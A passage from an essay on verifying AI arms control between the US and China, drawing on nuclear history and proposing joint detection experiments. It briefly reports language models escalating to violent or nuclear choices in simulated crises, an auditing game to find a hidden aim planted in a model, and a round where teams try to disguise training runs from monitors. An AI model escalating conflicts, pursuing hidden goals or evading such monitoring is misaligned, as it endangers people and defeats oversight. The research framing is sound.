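Some of her other evidence is weaker. She points out that Soviet nuclear warheads multiplied after the 1972 SALT I agreements, contrary to American hopes. But SALT I did not limit warheads, and the United States had begun to put several on each missile before the Soviet Union did. The increase is a good argument against the particular limit SALT I set, but it doesn't show that Moscow would have broken a better one. Governments also sometimes reached agreements without waiting for friendly relations. They signed the 1963 test ban less than a year after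 the Cuban missile crisis.

Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, replies that verified agreements helped both superpowers by reducing the risk of nuclear use and arguably preventing a worse arms race. A treaty can work with an untrustworthy rival if monitoring detects violations in time to respond. Dodge wants a team of official critics to challenge Washington's assumptions, but she doesn't recommend that it give up negotiating.

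Rivals would give up less under Daley's proposal than under a limit, because both could keep developing AI. Each might accept some monitoring in return for warning of the other's large training runs, since a government that fears surprise may spend heavily on unnecessary preparations. But he thinks this exchange is plausible only if neither country expects a small lead to become permanent and an emergency effort to catch up would cost more than secrecy is worth.

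### Which obstacles could more shared knowledge reduce?

Shared knowledge of measurement could reduce the secrecy problem. Engineers from both countries could design instruments that reveal less, and officials who understood them might stop fearing leaks that can't happen.

Sharing technical knowledge of AI systems could undermine trust between negotiators. Seismologists could exchange earthquake records without weakening their countries, but an AI company's training methods are valuable because its competitors don't have them. If American and Chinese engineers tried to build trust by explaining their best methods to each other, they would reveal the same secrets they feared inspectors might find.

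| Obstacle | Could more shared knowledge reduce it? |
|---|---|
| Inspections reveal more than they need to | Yes, through better instruments |
| A government exaggerates what inspectors would learn | Yes, if it trusts the experts who explain the instruments |
| Inspectors can't predict how a model will behave | Only after new research, because neither side has the knowledge |
| A country wrongly expects a lasting lead | Perhaps, but only by revealing how far ahead it really is |
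| A country rightly expects a lasting lead | No |
| A government intends to cheat | No, although better detection might deter it |

Missing knowledge is still the bigger obstacle to a treaty about how AI models behave, because inspectors couldn't judge compliance even with complete openness. Secrecy and conflicting interests probably matter more for a limit on large training runs. Inspectors could start with cameras, power meters and lists of chips, but the two governments would have to let them in.

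Governments' interests can also change before engineers finish their work. The United States and Russia both supported the Trilateral Initiative when it began in 1996, but they lost interest before their experts had equipment that everyone could trust.

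## How could rival states build a common technical basis before a treaty?

For methods to be ready when governments want to negotiate, experts would have to start developing them years earlier, as the Group of Scientific Experts did for the test ban.

### An exchange between verification experts

In September 2026 Panda and McKeon, who both have experience in nuclear weapons policy, proposed an expert verification exchange. They want people working on AI verification to assemble technical advisers and prepare now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. They worry that good technology may still fail because turning it into a diplomatic agreement and durable institutions is "an inherently human problem". Nuclear specialists have decades of experience with that problem, which few AI researchers share.

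Participants in such an exchange would probably learn the most about definitions and procedures, which Panda and McKeon call annoying but critical. A former missile inspector could explain that a treaty has to specify what equipment inspectors may carry and what happens when two instruments give different readings, and an AI engineer could explain why a power meter can't reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing. To prepare an American-Chinese agreement, the exchange would need both kinds of expert from both countries. If only Americans took part, it might improve American proposals without making them more acceptable to Beijing.

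Rival states could have their scientists work together on arms control technology, as American and Chinese nuclear scientists did in the 1990s. Three American weapons laboratories began working with Chinese colleagues in the middle of the decade, and in 1998 they jointly demonstrated equipment in Beijing for guarding and tracking nuclear material. The programme ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs, although the joint work on guarding material had little to do with warhead design.

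Friendly governments find joint technical projects easier. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovating Verification* describes a two-year project in which more than 40 experts studied new ways to verify nuclear agreements. The organisers worked with senior officials from the United States and with the governments of Britain, Norway and Sweden, which had little reason to fear one another's inspectors.

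American and Chinese experts still meet on less sensitive subjects. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026) summarises a Track 2 meeting in Vienna in December 2025 on how the two countries might collaborate on AI and nuclear energy. Experts get to know each other at such meetings, but neither side learns how to check the other. In November 2026 Perry World House announced a project to find measures on AI and nuclear weapons that both Beijing and different political leaders in Washington might accept. The project could help experts choose which rules to prepare for.

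### Teaching nuclear officials about AI

Some programmes try to close the gap between professions. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort*, the first trainees in this American programme include people who study how countries enforce nuclear rules and people who research the use of AI and satellites to monitor nuclear weapons. They take a technical course in the San Francisco Bay Area and then attend policy workshops. After a week with the group in the Bay Area, Murphy called in *Two Black Boxes* for shared literacy between AI developers and nuclear policymakers.

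AI specialists can learn from nuclear history in return. In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, younger researchers and graduate students spent two days working with data on past agreements. In *Trust but Quantify*, one of the resulting papers, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) consider how to measure the intensity of verification, since treaties differ in how many kinds of inspection they provide for and how much access inspectors get. An AI negotiator could use such a measure to judge whether a demand for access has any precedent.

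Courses like these could help officials ask better questions and recognise a bad answer. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador who had to use American names for Soviet weapons, would have benefited from one. But courses don't produce measurements that the other government accepts, and officials would still need those.

### Preparing before the technology is in use

Shaw and colleagues argue for anticipatory arms control, in which governments, AI companies and security experts shape a technology together before past choices limit their options. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, for example, prohibited nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed one there. The United States and the Soviet Union missed a similar chance with MIRVs, which were much harder to limit once the Americans had tested them.

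AI chips are a good candidate for early action because they take a long time to replace. If companies started in January 2027, enough chips with secure counters would not be in use until sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, according to the timetable Ansari cites.

It makes sense for rival states to agree on measuring instruments before they agree on limits, because an instrument such as a secure counter in a chip would be useful under many different limits. Agreeing on a limit early is riskier. Negotiators know less about a weapon that nobody has built, so they may limit the wrong thing, and they could easily choose a definition that engineers later get around.

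Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI researchers must help lead this work. They note that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, such as the neutron readings that helped inspectors tell the SS-20 from the SS-25. They see no equivalent for AI that could detect a harmful outcome in advance, and they don't think arms control specialists can invent one alone.

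American and Chinese scientists could repeat existing experiments together. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated to some degree, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including the Chinese model Qwen2.5. A joint study would give both governments some shared knowledge of what the models do, though a simulation may not show how a model would behave in a real crisis.

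### A joint experiment with a known answer

In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured the other side's nuclear explosion. An AI version would be cheaper to repeat, because a data centre can carry out many training runs in a month. It might work like this:

1. The two governments choose a data centre in a third country, with as much computing power as 1,000 H100 chips, and a model that anyone can already download.
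2. A neutral operator, perhaps a university, draws lots to decide whether the chips will train the model, answer questions with it or do something unrelated, such as a climate simulation. It records what they actually do and keeps the record sealed.
3. American and Chinese teams install their own power meters and network sensors, after examining each other's equipment.
4. After each run, both teams submit a sealed estimate of how much calculation the chips performed and state whether they think it was training.
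5. The operator opens its record, and the teams publish all their estimates beside the true figures.

At 40 per cent of capacity, the chips would perform about 4 × 10^17 operations a second, so a training run of 10^22 FLOP would take about seven hours. Sixty such runs would take 17 days. Renting the chips at two dollars an hour each would cost about $830,000. To measure how often the teams raised a false alarm, another 60 runs of other work would be needed, which would double the time and cost.

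Sixty training runs are enough for a useful result. If a method missed 5 per cent of training runs, its chance of recognising all 60 would be

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046,

or less than 5 per cent. A team that recognised every run could therefore be fairly confident that its method would miss fewer than one in 20 under the same conditions.

The published comparison would also show what kind of mistakes each team made. In this invented example, all figures are in units of 10^22 FLOP:

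| Run | True amount | Team A's estimate | Team B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |

Team A's estimates are always 50 per cent too high, perhaps because it assumed that the chips were working at half their capacity when the true figure was a third. Under a treaty with a limit of 10^26 FLOP, it would mistake a legal run of 8 × 10^25 for an illegal one of 1.2 × 10^26. The Reagan administration's accusations about Soviet tests probably rested on an error of this kind. Once Team A knew about its error, it could divide its estimates by 1.5. Team B's errors go in both directions, so no single correction would remove them, and a treaty would have to allow a margin of error.

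In a second round, one team could run the chips and try to disguise a training run while the other tried to find it, and then they could swap roles. This would be harder and more useful, since the programs that recognise training have mostly been tested with cooperative users. Even then, a method that worked on 1,000 chips might fail on the 29,000 needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

Scientists from rival states could test ways of examining a model's behaviour by training a hidden tendency into an open model and asking a team from each state to find it. Anthropic ran a similar exercise in 2025 with four teams of researchers. Three of them found the model's hidden aim. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its weights or training data, did not. A joint exercise would show negotiators how much access inspectors need to find a planted tendency, although a tendency that arises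 by itself could be harder to find.

### What had happened by December 2026

The nonprofit OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic have demonstrated one part of such an experiment. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, they showed how several organisations could inspect code together and then run it on data that each wanted to keep private. The demonstration did not involve rival governments trying to catch each other cheating.

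Public accounts of the 2026 talks between Washington and Beijing mention a dialogue, a channel for incidents and an exchange of testing practices, but no joint experiment or funding for one, though the two governments could be preparing something in secret. There is at least some demand in the industry for technical tools. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on 28 July leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

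David (in Somerville) (2026), who warns that he is not an expert, argues in his survey of the field, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, that better tools would let data centres shut down during a pause reopen for permitted work. If he is right, a successful experiment could make a government more willing to sign a treaty, because signing would mean giving up less.

### The risks of working together

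The joint experiment would expose few secrets if it used an open model and rented chips. Each government could still see how its rival detects training and look for ways to avoid detection. The teams could use commercial instruments instead of their best ones, but then the experiment would underestimate what each country can detect.

Lawfare suggests that code could protect secrets better than human inspectors, since everyone can examine it and confirm that it keeps and transmits only what the job requires. This would help with exchanging private data, provided that both sides also trusted the computer running the code. It wouldn't help with conferences or training courses, because the people who attend can't prove that they have forgotten what they heard.

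Cooperation could also help a rival build better models. Engineers who explain how to verify an efficient training run may also reveal what makes it efficient. The experiment could avoid most of this risk by using old, public training code that neither team is allowed to improve. Panda and McKeon's exchange would also be fairly safe if it kept to definitions and procedures. Fujimoto and Benz want leading AI researchers to design the methods, which is riskier because those researchers know the most about training new models. Anticipatory arms control could be riskier still, since companies might have to discuss products they haven't released.

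Experts might also fix a number before they have enough data, as the Geneva experts did in 1958. To avoid this, scientists running an AI experiment could publish margins of error, repeat the work on each new generation of chips and leave treaty limits to the negotiators. The Group of Scientific Experts had a similar division of labour. Agreements made when a technology hardly exists offer much less protection against fixing a number too early.

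Experts may also follow their governments, as they did in 1959, when delegations that had already seen the seismic readings argued about which ones to leave out. In the AI experiment, the teams could agree beforehand on when to discard a reading. They would submit their estimates without knowing the true figure, so an expert who distorted a result to help his government would risk being publicly wrong. Exchanges and courses lack this safeguard, because participants can repeat the official view and no one can test it. A government can also withdraw its scientists, as Moscow did from joint seismic research in 1960.

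### Bringing in the companies

American diplomats can get help on nuclear questions from laboratories that work for their government. Exchange Monitor (2026), citing Axios, reports that in June 2026 envoys preparing for talks with Iran consulted about 100 experts from those laboratories. Some had travelled with the envoys to earlier negotiations. Envoys preparing an AI treaty would find many of the equivalent experts at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

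Governments and companies have already combined their knowledge on a narrower problem. *NNSA teams up with AI company* (Salem, 2025) reports that the agency in charge of the American nuclear stockpile worked with Anthropic on a tool to detect when an AI model is giving out dangerous nuclear knowledge. Anthropic understood its model, and the government had the classified knowledge needed to judge its answers. The Federation of American Scientists suggests regular channels of communication among government, AI developers, national laboratories, military operators and outside experts.

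For an American-Chinese experiment, such a group would also need Chinese developers and the companies that make chips and run data centres. They would all have a stake in the result, so a chip company might favour a check that only its own chips can perform, and a developer might exaggerate how much an inspection would expose. Governments therefore need technical staff of their own who can question what the companies tell them.

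The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals is a partial precedent. Its technical panel has included many experts from industry, who advised governments on which chemicals companies could replace and how soon. But some companies could profit from selling the replacements, so they had a reason to share what they knew. AI companies would have less to gain from showing inspectors how to limit their training runs.

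### The UN call and the problem of speed

In Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wants the framework to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026). He also wants to help every country put these measures into practice, so that the ability to test AI isn't confined to a few rich ones.

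Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that António Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He pointed to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is meant to give all countries the same evidence. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the 40-member panel. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres calls it the first global, fully independent scientific body of its kind.

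The panel could help governments agree on what the published evidence shows. It would be less useful for checking a rival's data centre unless governments and companies gave it access, instruments and permanent technical staff. Independence doesn't guarantee American support, which the second International AI Safety Report lacked.

The panel reports once a year, which may be too slow for some purposes. If training efficiency grows sixfold a year, a figure for the compute needed to reach a dangerous capability could be six times too high by the next report. In June 2026, the panel warned that AI was outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*.

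A standing technical body would keep up with chips and power meters more easily than with what models can do. New kinds of chip appear every year or two, and engineers could test their instruments on each one before many data centres had installed it. Tests of model capabilities would need almost continuous revision, and the body would need to see new models before their release.

Governments could probably agree within a year on common terms, a format for reporting incidents and a plan for joint experiments. They are unlikely to have secure chips or reliable tests of model behaviour by then, so a framework with numerical limits would risk repeating the mistake of 1958. Guterres said in Barbados that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a few companies. He leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will have to persuade Washington and Beijing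 to take part.
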